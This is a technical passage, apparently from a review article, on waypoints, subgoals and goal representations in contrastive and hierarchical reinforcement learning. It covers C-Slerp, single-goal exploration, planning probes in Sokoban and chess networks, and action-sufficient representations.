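The agent can skip waypoints. C-Slerp samples an action from the low-level policy for each waypoint and for the goal, then uses the critic to score how likely each action is to lead to its target. The agent aims for the furthest target with a score of at least 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, or for the first waypoint if none qualifies. If −30°, −60° and the goal scored 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the agent would aim for −60°. It makes a new plan every ten steps, whether or not it has reached its target.

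A single wrong score can make this rule fail. If the critic mistakenly gave the goal a score of 0.5, the agent would skip both waypoints. Scores for different targets are also not strictly comparable, so the 0.4 threshold is only a rough test of whether the policy can reach a waypoint.

### Twelve tasks

Park and colleagues tested C-Slerp on twelve simulated tasks. In six, an ant or a humanoid had to reach a position, usually through a maze. In the other six, the agent had to arrange cubes into a structure such as a tower. Some of the cube tasks used a gripper, which had to grasp and release each cube. In the others, the policy selected a cube and applied force directly to it.

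The eight-cube tower was one of the tasks without a gripper. The tallest tower with a gripper had five cubes, but its test episodes were longer, at up to 1,200 steps compared with 500 for the eight-cube tower. In the cube tasks, C-Slerp never planned more than three waypoints at once, so its waypoints do not correspond to one cube each.

The competing methods were ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning, an online version of HIQL, the landmark method L3P, a standard algorithm with hindsight relabelling, and RIS (2021), which uses imagined subgoals to train a flat policy. C-Slerp had the highest success rate on most tasks. Without a gripper, ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning did about as well on a two-cube tower, but C-Slerp's lead grew with the number of cubes. With a gripper, only C-Slerp succeeded on all the stacking tasks, and no other method ever completed the five-cube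 tower. Several methods did about as well as C-Slerp on the shorter locomotion tasks, but C-Slerp did better on the longer ones.

The agents in these comparisons differ in more than their waypoints. HIQL's value network had three hidden layers, while C-Slerp used networks with a depth of 8 or 16 and generally did better with deeper ones. For the cubes, C-Slerp's batches also included several pairs from the same trajectory, so some of a pair's negatives came from its own trajectory. Park and colleagues took this technique from *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025), which builds on the interpolation result from 2024.

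Tests that change one component at a time are better evidence that the waypoints matter. When Park and colleagues fixed K, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower and ended with a lower success rate in a long ant maze. One of these versions had K = 0 and always aimed straight for the goal, so C-Slerp's success on the tower cannot come from its representation alone. A larger fixed K did not reliably help. Ordinary contrastive learning also remained far behind when its average look-ahead rose from 100 steps to 200 or 1,000.

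Fixing which waypoint the agent pursued also lowered performance. Among fixed choices, the first or second waypoint worked better for the tower, and later ones worked better in the maze. The agent did not learn the tested tasks when R left the vectors unchanged. With a random rotation fixed during training, it learned, but its performance was unstable.

The number of waypoints generally fell as the agent approached its goal. In one humanoid maze, it rose again after the humanoid had reached the goal and fallen over, because the goal included the height of its torso. Trained planners, such as Ke and colleagues', can also adapt to the remaining distance. Choi and colleagues' network produces subgoals that begin to overlap as the agent nears its goal. C-Slerp makes a similar adjustment without a trained planner.

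Waypoints also helped when the goal never varied. In two ant mazes, Park and colleagues trained agents only on the most distant goal. C-Slerp had the highest success rate, and the only other methods that ever succeeded were ordinary contrastive learning and L3P.

All of these experiments took place in simulation, where the agent received exact positions and velocities rather than camera images. The agent also needed a very large number of interactions, which would be expensive to collect on a real robot. Park and colleagues suggest reducing that cost by learning from existing recordings.

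### When the assumptions fail

#### Vectors that are not evenly spread

Both formulas assume that the vectors are as spread out as possible, either in a Gaussian cloud or over a sphere. The loss encourages this but does not guarantee it, and in the ant mazes it cannot be exactly true. Goals there are positions with two coordinates, which the encoder maps to points on a sphere in 128 dimensions. Because the encoder is continuous, their encodings form a two-dimensional surface that covers almost none of the sphere.

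An exact calculation would favour waypoints in regions where many visited states have their vectors, but the formulas leave this out. C-Slerp would place a waypoint near −60° in the two-dimensional example even if no state had a vector there. Eysenbach and colleagues say it is still unknown how errors in their assumptions affect the plans. C-Slerp's results show that an approximate fit can be good enough for some tasks, but they don't show how poor the fit can get before planning fails.

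#### Two separate routes

In the four-room grid, a robot can get from room A to room C through either B or D. The correct distribution for a waypoint halfway there has two peaks, one in B and one in D. A Gaussian has only one peak, so its mean can fall between the two rooms.

Suppose A and C have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), B and D have the vectors (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71), and R leaves vectors unchanged. The waypoint halfway along the arc from A to C is (0.71, 0.71, 0), which is equally similar to B and D. This vector gives a policy no clear basis for choosing one door over the other.

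Replanning may break the tie. If the robot happens to move towards B until its vector is halfway between those of A and B, the new waypoint's similarity is 0.85 to B and 0.49 to D, which favours continuing towards B. But the robot could also waver near the start, because a small movement either way would change which room the waypoint is more similar to.

Syed, Parimi and Williams (2026) note in *MoMo* that existing contrastive planners produce only one kind of behaviour for a given start and goal, so they let the user choose between cautious and risky routes. They label each recorded trajectory with a number from 0 to 1, based on the average cost of its riskiest steps, such as those close to obstacles. The encoder and the matrix A both depend on this number. In six simulated environments, the risk of the planned waypoints rose with the chosen setting, with rank correlations from 0.82 to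 1. In one case, the cautious and risky settings produced different routes.

Simply adding the label to each state worked less well. A positive always has the same label as its starting state, so the network can often identify the positive without learning how states relate in time. MoMo's own approach separates routes only by risk. If the routes through B and D were equally safe, the label would not distinguish the two routes, and the average could still lie between them.

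#### Waypoints that match no state

An interpolated vector may not correspond to any state. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, illustrates this with Mountain Car, a simple game in which a car has to get up a hill. It compares a straight line through an image encoder's vectors with a curve that follows them, and the pictures blur where no real states are nearby.

C-Slerp gives the interpolated vector directly to the low-level policy, which has trained only on vectors of real states. The policy may still act sensibly if the vector is close to a real one. Otherwise, the reachability check offers little protection, because the critic has not trained on such vectors either.

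To locate the waypoints in the mazes, Park and colleagues plotted the position whose vector was most similar to each one. These positions lay along the path to the goal. But this search always returns a position, even when the match is poor, so the plots do not show how closely the waypoints resemble real states. For L3P, however, Park and colleagues replaced the computed landmarks with states from memory, because the computed ones could fall in places the agent cannot reach.

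The 2024 method also matches each waypoint to the recorded state with the nearest vector. This guarantees that the target is a real state, but it may not be a useful one, since it may be on the wrong side of a wall. Syed and colleagues warn that if the recorded states are sparse, this step can replace a safe waypoint with an unsafe state.

Trained planners make similar mistakes. *Beyond Waypoints* (2026) reports that planners for robots that navigate by verbal instructions often give high scores to waypoints inside obstacles or beyond gaps the robot cannot cross, and that following them leads to collisions. Recorded subgoals help keep HIQL's high-level policy close to real states, but an interpolation formula doesn't have them.

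## Intermediate goals that form without being specified

Some agents approach distant goals in stages even though they have no high-level policy and no formula for waypoints. Researchers have found this behaviour in contrastive agents that pursue a single distant goal, and have found signs of planned intermediate steps inside networks that learned to play games.

### One distant goal and no reward

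Agents trained with contrastive reinforcement learning usually practise on goals of varying difficulty. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) changed only this, giving their agent the same hard goal in every episode. The agent received a single observation of the goal state, such as a block in the left-hand bin, and no reward, demonstrations or subgoals.

Three of the tasks used a simulated robot arm, and the fourth used a point in a spiral maze. The table shows results for random actions alongside the number of episodes the agent needed before its first success, averaged over five runs.

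| Task | Successes with random actions | Episodes before the agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |
| Get through a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |

In all three arm tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and carry it. These skills appeared before it had completed the task. Some behaviors had no obvious use, such as flipping the lid over or pushing the block far away. Different runs also ended with different solutions. In one, the arm pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it across, while in another it gripped and lifted the block.

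The agent succeeded more often on all four tasks than one that practised on easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. Liu and colleagues also tested RIS, the method with imagined subgoals, and three versions of a standard algorithm, one of which received a detailed reward for progress. These agents rarely reached the goal, except for RIS in the spiral maze.

The hard goal determined only how the agent collected data. Policy updates still used many goals from memory, and restricting them to the hard goal lowered performance, so specialising in a single task does not explain the result. The method also stopped working well when the critic was one large network that took state, action and goal together, instead of an inner product of two vectors. Liu and colleagues concluded that the representations probably drive the exploration, but wrote that they did not know how.

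### Goal similarity works like a reward

Before the first success, no recorded trajectory contains the goal, so the critic has no data to estimate the chance of reaching it. Its scores for the goal still vary by state, and the policy follows them. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, worked out where these scores lead the agent.

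Their analysis uses the goal similarity ψ(s)ᵀψ(g), with the same network encoding the state and the goal. All vectors have length 1, so the similarity lies between −1 and 1. Bastankhah and colleagues assume that training makes the vector for a state and action equal to the average vector of the states that follow:

φ(s, a) = E[ψ(later state)]

Multiplying both sides by ψ(g) turns the critic's score into an average of goal similarities. If uₖ is the expected goal similarity k steps later, then

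φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) = (1 − γ) × (u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …)

This is the earlier formula for Q(s, a, g) with goal similarity in place of the probability of being at the goal. A policy that maximises the score therefore behaves as if it received a reward at every step for being in a state whose vector resembles the goal's.

Suppose the robot in room A has a goal in room C. The states that follow have a weighted average goal similarity of 0.6 if it takes the doorway to B and 0.2 if it takes the doorway to D. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where the score is this average and τ controls how random the choice is. At τ = 0.1, the robot is about 55 times as likely to choose B as D. If failed trips then lower B's average to 0.1, the robot becomes about 2.7 times as likely to choose D as B.

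The assumption about average vectors holds in two idealised cases: when the recorded trajectories have no states in common, and when the vectors are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. In the second case, the two sides of the equation are only proportional, but this doesn't change which action scores highest. In a real maze, the result is an approximation because trajectories cross and the states don't fill a high-dimensional sphere.

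### How failed trips lower the similarity

If the hidden reward never changed, the agent would keep returning to whichever region happened to look most like the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, contrastive training very probably prevents this by reducing the goal similarity of every recorded state to zero. The goal must not appear among the recorded later states, and its vector must stay fixed. All other vectors must start with the same component in the goal's direction, plus independent random noise. The proof also requires many dimensions, large batches and small updates.

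This happens because a component common to all vectors adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help the network distinguish positives from negatives. The updates don't change this component, but they enlarge the parts that differ between states. When the program scales each vector back to length 1, the common component shrinks. For example, a vector might have a component of 0.8 towards the goal and 0.6 in other directions. If an update raises the 0.6 to 0.7, the length becomes 1.06, and rescaling reduces the component towards the goal to 0.75.

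This argument depends on the rescaling. Liu and colleagues (2024) did not rescale their vectors, so the proof does not directly cover their agent.

Once the agent reaches the goal, training treats the goal as a positive example for the states that led to it and pulls their vectors towards the goal's vector. This leaves a trail of states with high similarity to the goal, which the policy can follow. Bastankhah and colleagues have no proof for this part, but they observed such trails in their experiments.

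### Testing the explanation

To find out whether the exploration depends on a neural network, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version without one. It stores a vector of 16 numbers for each state and updates these vectors with the InfoNCE loss. It is also given the state that each action leads to. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three places without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

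The agent solved the puzzle, and its vectors changed as the theory predicts. The states it visited most came to have the lowest goal similarity before it reached the goal and the highest afterwards.

Another version of the agent stored a separate number for every pair of states instead of a vector for each state. It needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. This is probably because updating a vector changes that state's similarity to all other states, including a goal the agent has never seen, while a table of separate numbers leaves the entry for an unvisited goal unchanged. This result fits the earlier finding that the method needs an inner product, and it shows that this kind of exploration doesn't require a deep network.

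Bastankhah and colleagues also gave the agent an imaginary goal, a random vector that belonged to no state in a four-room maze. All states started out similar to this vector. The first room the agent visited was the first to lose that similarity, and the last room it reached was the last. The agent eventually covered the whole maze and then wandered at random. When Liu and colleagues gave their neural-network agent an impossible goal, it got stuck and left many states unvisited. Bastankhah and colleagues' simplified version therefore explores more thoroughly than the full algorithm, at least in this situation.

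The single-goal agent does not simply seek novelty. In one test, a room contained an extra number that changed at random at every step, so there was always something new to observe. An agent with a novelty bonus visited 91% of the possible combinations of position and number, while the single-goal agent visited 36%. Without the random number, the figures were 82% for the agent with the novelty bonus and 90% for the single-goal agent.

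#### Changing what looks like the goal

Bastankhah and colleagues used three interventions in mazes to test whether goal similarity causes the agent's choices. They moved a partly trained agent to a starting point nearer the goal. The agent went to the closest region with high goal similarity, even when it could have reached the goal by a shorter path.

They then gave a patch of states in the top-right room the same vector as the goal and kept that vector fixed. The agent visited that room much more often than before. Even when it reached the true goal, it frequently detoured through the patch on the way.

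In the opposite test, Bastankhah and colleagues gave every state in one room the negative of the goal's vector. The agent avoided the room during and after training and found other routes to the goal. The researchers suggest that designers could use this method to keep agents out of dangerous areas.

These experiments are good evidence that goal similarity guides the agent in mazes. For the robot arm, the evidence is only observational. In the task with two bins, the hand moved to regions with high similarity, and the similarity of those regions later fell, but nobody edited the vectors to see whether the hand would follow. The theory also doesn't predict that pushing comes before grasping. Liu and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the order: the arm must be able to reach an object before it can push or grip it.

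The agent is drawn to these regions only because their vectors resemble the goal's, not because they lie on the route, as a doorway might. They are more like wrong guesses about where the goal is, which the agent checks one by one. The skills it learns while checking them can later help it reach the goal.

### Decodable, causal and lasting

The table shows what different tests for an intermediate goal would establish about a robot that passes through the A–B doorway.

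| Kind of evidence | Result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The network's activity predicts that the robot will go through the doorway | Whether the network uses this information |
| Causal | Editing that activity changes the robot's route | Whether the doorway matters only as a way to the goal |
| Lasting | The robot still heads for the doorway when it no longer leads to the goal | Whether the robot prefers the doorway or has not detected the change |

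The patch experiment is causal evidence, but it doesn't show a lasting preference, because the patch attracted the agent only while the experimenters kept its vector fixed. In normal training, a region that doesn't contain the goal stops attracting the agent after enough visits.

### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network trained on ordinary reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned from 250 million moves and has no separate model of the game to search. Its design, DRC, processes the board in three layers and repeats the computation three times before each move. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square.

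Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that make predictions from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off the square and which way. Both did far better than probes that were given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information.

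The predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still computing its plan.

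To test whether the agent used these plans, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

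| Layer edited | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

Random vectors sometimes changed the route too, so disturbing the network can be enough. But the probe vectors worked much more often, especially in the third layer. The edits marked only the start of the long route, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the network filled in the rest of the new plan. The edits are therefore unlikely to have merely forced individual moves.

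The agent also seemed to benefit more from planning as its ability to plan developed. Bush and colleagues tested 50 versions of the agent saved during training. When given extra time before the first move, the versions whose plans were easier to decode generally had a larger increase in the number of levels they solved.

### From probes to the network's weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that another Sokoban network of the same design stores its plan in a form that can be read without a probe. Each layer of the network keeps 32 numbers, called *channels*, for every square. In some channels, a high value on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right.

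Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold parts of a path. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of solved levels by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to only 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

They also traced how the network builds its plans. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes remain, the one with the higher values suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active. Strengthening the weights that extend paths let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40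 level. The main components also appeared in four other independently trained networks.

This supports Bush and colleagues' account of how the plan grows, but Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the use of probes, arguing that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. When they tested whether edits could change the agent's next action, editing the channels for box moves succeeded 86% of the time and editing along a probe's vector succeeded 83% of the time. For player moves, the figures were 53% and 21%. The criticism therefore matters more for player moves than for box moves. It does not invalidate the earlier route experiments, which used a different network and measured whole solutions instead of single actions.

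Taufeeque and colleagues make the more contentious claim that their network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They say its path channels act partly as a learned value function. These values differ from the training reward, which deducts 0.1 per step, because the channels do not record path length. The agent tends to take shorter routes only because they usually connect to the target sooner. Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly the term is defined. It constructs and compares routes internally, but it builds its values from the boxes, targets and walls on the current board. The experiments do not show that it values an intermediate square for its own sake.

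*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested whether AI systems could rediscover Bush and colleagues' results. Du and Chung gave a group of language-model agents the game, a trained network and the research question, but not the findings. The group recovered 76% of the findings on average. It did best on what probes can decode and worse on how plans form and what edits do, and it missed that plans grow from both ends. This is weaker than an independent replication, since Chung is also an author of the 2025 Sokoban study. The language models may also have seen the original paper in training, although other systems built on the same models recovered at most 19%. Early on, those systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for, which shows how much a probing study depends on guessing what the network represents.

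### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The program normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but they examined the network alone. Unlike the Sokoban agent, this network was trained to predict which moves the search would favour, so it may have learned to look ahead by imitating a program that does so explicitly.

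The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They asked whether Leela represents the player's next move after the opponent's reply. A probe identified this move with 92% accuracy.

To test whether the information matters, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on the changed position. They then copied its activity for a single square into a run on the original position. In one layer, doing this for the square where the later move ends had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the equivalent drop was from 50% to about 37%.

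The choice of puzzles limits the conclusions that can be drawn from these results. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not end on the same square as the first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but the strength of these signs depended heavily on the type of puzzle.

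A network can also compute a plan that its final output doesn't follow. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would choose at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the future moves were still decodable and still affected the output.

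Most of the correct solutions involved sacrificing a piece, but Leela usually played a quieter move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's last layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. So a represented future move can influence a decision without determining it, and finding the move with a probe doesn't guarantee that the network will play towards it.

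### Evidence for a lasting preference

The planned squares in Sokoban and the future moves in chess depend on the current position. A square that matters in one level may be irrelevant in the next, and the network computes a new plan. We would expect this of instrumental goals, although the experiments were not designed to test whether an agent would keep pursuing an intermediate state that had become useless.

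A maze-solving network offers a clearer case of a lasting attraction. It was trained to find cheese that was always in the top-right part of the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that the network often still went to the top-right corner when the cheese was elsewhere, even though some of its channels tracked the cheese's location. But the corner had been the location of the final goal in training, not a step on the way to it, so this result does not show that an agent can come to value a subgoal for its own sake.

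## When the representation groups the wrong states

An agent uses its representation to judge whether it has reached a subgoal and how far away it is. These judgments can be wrong if the representation includes irrelevant detail that makes the wrong states look alike, or leaves out a detail the agent needs to act.

### Sorting by walls instead of progress

*Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* describes a clear case of the first problem, which occurs in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Every recorded trajectory comes from a different level with its own walls, so the negatives in a contrastive batch come from other levels. The network can then pick out the right later state by comparing walls, without learning anything about how the boxes move.

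Suppose a network gives a score of 10 to any two states with the same walls and 0 to all other pairs. In a batch of 512, the right answer then gets a probability of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 511), or 0.98, in the InfoNCE loss. The loss is only 0.02, so training has little left to improve. But when the agent plays a level, every state it can reach has the same walls and therefore the same score, so the opening position looks as close to the solution as a position one push away.

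The trained network behaved much like this. It learned to tell positives from negatives with almost 100% accuracy nearly at once, but the distances between its vectors were a poor measure of how many moves separated the states. When the researchers plotted the vectors in two dimensions, each trajectory formed its own tight cluster.

The paper calls whatever stays constant throughout a trajectory its *context*. In Sokoban, the context c consists of the walls and the target squares, while the player and the boxes move. The ideal critic would learn about both parts. For a state x and a later state x₊, the ratio behind its score is a product:

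p(x₊ | x) / p(x₊) = [p(x₊ | c) / p(x₊)] × [p(x₊ | x) / p(x₊ | c)]

Suppose the data contain 1,000 levels with 100 states each. Recognising the level makes the right later state 1,000 times easier to guess. Knowing the current position within the level might narrow the 100 states down to 20, which makes the guess only five times easier. The network learns to recognise the level first, which lowers the loss so much that little training signal is left for learning the position.

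### Negatives from the same trajectory

The paper's remedy, CRTR, makes recognising the level useless. In an idealised version, all the candidates come from the same level. Training then maximises a lower bound on I(X; X₊ | C). The symbol I stands for *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much the current state reveals about the later one when the level is already known. A standard identity gives

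I(X; X₊ | C) = I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C) + I(X₊; C | X)

The last term is zero in Sokoban because the current state already shows the walls. This leaves I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C), where the first term is the quantity that ordinary contrastive learning maximises and the second is the information the later state gives about the level. In the example, the difference is log 5,000 − log 1,000 = log 5.

The network can still use information about the walls. A wall between a box and its target affects which states can follow, so accounting for it improves the score.

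In practice, a program cannot tell which parts of an unfamiliar observation are context. For example, nothing on a Sokoban board shows that boxes move and walls don't. CRTR avoids having to identify the context by drawing more than one pair from each trajectory in the batch. With two pairs per trajectory, each pair has one negative from its own level. A network that only compares walls gives this negative the same score as the right answer, and in the example above its loss rises from 0.02 to 0.70. To reduce the loss, the network has to distinguish earlier and later states of the same level.

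How these negatives enter the batch also matters. Adding an extra state from the trajectory purely as a negative worked poorly. The researchers suggest that such a state can drift arbitrarily far away because no positive pulls it back. In CRTR, each negative from the same trajectory also belongs to a positive pair. Using only same-trajectory negatives lowered performance too.

### Five puzzles

The researchers tested CRTR on Sokoban, Digit Jumper, Rubik's Cube, the 15-puzzle and Lights Out. In Digit Jumper, the number on each square sets the length of the next jump, and the numbers stay the same throughout a trajectory. Rubik's Cube, the 15-puzzle and Lights Out have no constant context, but much of the puzzle changes slowly. For well-shuffled cubes, counting how many stickers differ was enough to classify pairs with 90% accuracy.

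When the distances between vectors guided a search, CRTR was among the best methods on all five puzzles. Its largest gains were in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, the two puzzles with a constant context.

The researchers then removed the search, so the agent moved to whichever unvisited neighbouring state looked closest to the goal, for up to 6,000 moves. The paper gives average solution lengths for two of the puzzles.

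| Puzzle | Solved by CRTR without search | Average moves, CRTR | Average moves, ordinary contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | all | 449 | 1,830 |
| 15-puzzle | nearly all | 82 | 120 |
| Lights Out | nearly all | – | – |
| Digit Jumper | nearly all | – | – |
| Sokoban | a small share | – | – |

Sokoban probably remained hard because an agent that only looks one move ahead often notices a fatal push too late.

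Without search, CRTR's agent solved every Rubik's Cube within a limit of 6,000 states, but took about 449 moves. A best-first search with the same representation found solutions of about 57 moves on average, but solved only 63% of the cubes within that limit. Any cube can be solved in 26 moves or fewer, and beginners' methods take about 100.

On the way to a solution, the agent often assembled blocks of matching pieces, as people do, although it had trained only on random moves. These blocks look like learned subgoals, but nobody tested whether they influence the agent's choices.

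### Subgoals that cannot express what is needed

Removing detail can also go too far, because a high-level policy can only specify outcomes that its subgoals can describe. If a subgoal includes the position of a robot's hand but not whether the hand is closed, the high-level policy cannot set a grasp as a subgoal.

Nachum and colleagues, who developed HIRO, derived a limit on the resulting loss in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the simplest version, the high-level policy sets a new subgoal at every step. Suppose that for every state and action, there is a subgoal that makes the low-level policy produce almost the same next states as that action would. "Almost" means that the probability of any outcome differs by at most ε. If rewards lie between −R and R, the best policy that works through subgoals loses at most

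2γεR / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy of any kind. To see why, note that the value of a state lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). At worst, one imperfect step moves a share ε of the probability from the best next state to the worst one, which costs 2γεR/(1 − γ). The same error can happen at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ again.

With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.8 on a scale from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 198 on a scale from −100 to 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. But a large ε doesn't prove that the loss is large, because the task may never require the action that the subgoals cannot express.

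### Equal values, different actions

A representation can lose a necessary distinction even when it gives exactly the right values. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) found this problem in HIQL, whose subgoal vectors come from inside its value network, in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*. HIQL trains those vectors to predict values, but not to show which way to go.

Suppose the robot stands in the centre of room A, which is five cells by five. The A–B doorway is three moves to the right, and the A–D doorway is three moves down. At γ = 0.9, both have a value of 0.73. If the representation stores only the distance from the robot to the subgoal, both doorways have the same representation, 3. This is enough to calculate their values, but the low-level policy receives the same input whether it should go right or down. If the two subgoals are equally common, it can choose the correct direction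 at most half the time.

Write S for the state, G for the goal, A for the best action and Z for the vector that represents the goal. The representation is *action-sufficient* if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

In other words, once the state and the vector are known, the full goal gives no more information about the best action. In the doorway example, the lost information is log 2, or about 0.69, and it falls to zero if the vector also includes the direction. A representation is *value-sufficient* if the same condition holds for the value instead of the best action.

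Hyeon and colleagues use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to measure the average mismatch between a low-level policy and the best policy. They prove that this mismatch is the sum of a modelling error and I(A; G | S, Z), the information that the representation has lost. More data and better training can reduce only the modelling error.

They tested the idea in a grid world with two cubes and a gripper. The world has only 4,352 states, so they could calculate both kinds of loss exactly.

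| What the representation keeps | Lost information about value | Lost information about action |
|---|---|---|
| Full relative positions | 0 | 0 |
| Directions without distances | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Distances without directions | 0 | 0.08 |
| Value only | 0 | 0.23 |

Across 2,000 randomly generated representations, the agent's success rate depended much more on how much information about actions was lost than on how much was lost about values. Directions alone worked well, even though they aren't enough to calculate values.

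In the OGBench cube tasks, the researchers then gave low-level policies the correct subgoals from an optimal trajectory. A policy that used HIQL's value-based vectors still succeeded much less often than one that had learned its vectors and actions together. The value function itself was not the problem, since its values generally rose along the trajectory, as they should.

The table shows success rates for complete agents, in percent. The two hierarchical agents are versions of HIQL that differ only in how they learn their subgoal vectors.

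| Task | Value-based vectors | Action-based vectors | Flat implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26 | 42 | 69 |
| Three cubes | 16 | 41 | 30 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Scene | 56 | 78 | 53 |
| Cubes, camera images | 5 | 53 | 1 |
| Scene, camera images | 23 | 53 | 10 |

Action-based vectors helped on every task, and most of all with camera images, which contain a lot of irrelevant detail. But with two cubes, the flat method was still much better than the hierarchy.

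Using the complete subgoal state instead of a vector loses no information about actions, but it scored only 27% with two cubes and 23% with three. The high-level policy then has to predict many details irrelevant to the task. A good representation therefore has to leave out enough detail for the high-level policy to predict it, while keeping what the low-level policy needs.

### Grouping by action

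Wibault and colleagues also train the subgoal vectors together with the low-level policy, so situations that call for similar actions get similar vectors, as in CARL. Unlike HIQL's agents, theirs have a separate value function for each level, so the two levels can discard different details.

Their main reason is that grouping makes better use of limited data. For a flat policy in a finite environment, they give an error bound proportional to

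√(|S||G||A|κ / ((1 − γ)³N))

where |S|, |G| and |A| are the numbers of states, goals and actions, and N is the size of the dataset. The factor κ grows when the recordings rarely contain what the best policy would do. If an agent could treat every 100 combinations of state and goal as one, the bound would fall by a factor of ten. Grouping can also reduce κ, because a good turn around one corner can make up for missing data at another. These gains depend on the grouped situations really requiring the same action.

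In the giant humanoid maze, one of their agents succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 22% for HIQL. On a 16-button puzzle, the scores were 78% and 49%.

A second version groups more states together because its low-level value function receives only the difference between the waypoint and the current state. A waypoint two metres east therefore looks the same everywhere, even if a wall is in the way. This version scored 88% on the button puzzle and 67% with two cubes, where the first version scored 53%. But in the giant point-mass maze it scored 16%, compared with 48% for the first version. Wibault and colleagues suggest that losing absolute position does more harm in such simple, well-covered environments.

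### Describing a goal by its distances

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by the list of temporal distances to it from every other state. This would distinguish the two doorways in the example. Both are three moves from the centre of the room, but an agent at the A–B doorway is 0 moves from that doorway and 6 from the A–D doorway, so the two lists differ.

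The full list of distances provably contains enough information for an optimal policy and ignores noise in the observation. Two images of the same situation against different backgrounds have the same list, because the distances to that situation are the same.

Hyeon and colleagues argue that a representation like this keeps too much information. If a vector depends only on the goal and gives the right value from every state, it can never merge two different goals, even if the difference is irrelevant to the task. The two papers are consistent because Hyeon and colleagues count every distinct observation as a separate goal, while in the noise theorem all views of the same situation count as one goal. A dual representation can therefore leave out a flickering background, but it still records the position of a cube the robot doesn't need to move.

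A real agent doesn't know all these distances. Park and colleagues train a value function that is the inner product of a state vector and a goal vector, then give the goal vector to a separately trained policy. With one learning algorithm, average success on 13 tasks rose from 34% with the original goals to 41% with the goal vectors, and success with two cubes rose from 35% to 60%. The best of four other learned representations averaged 35% on the 13 tasks.

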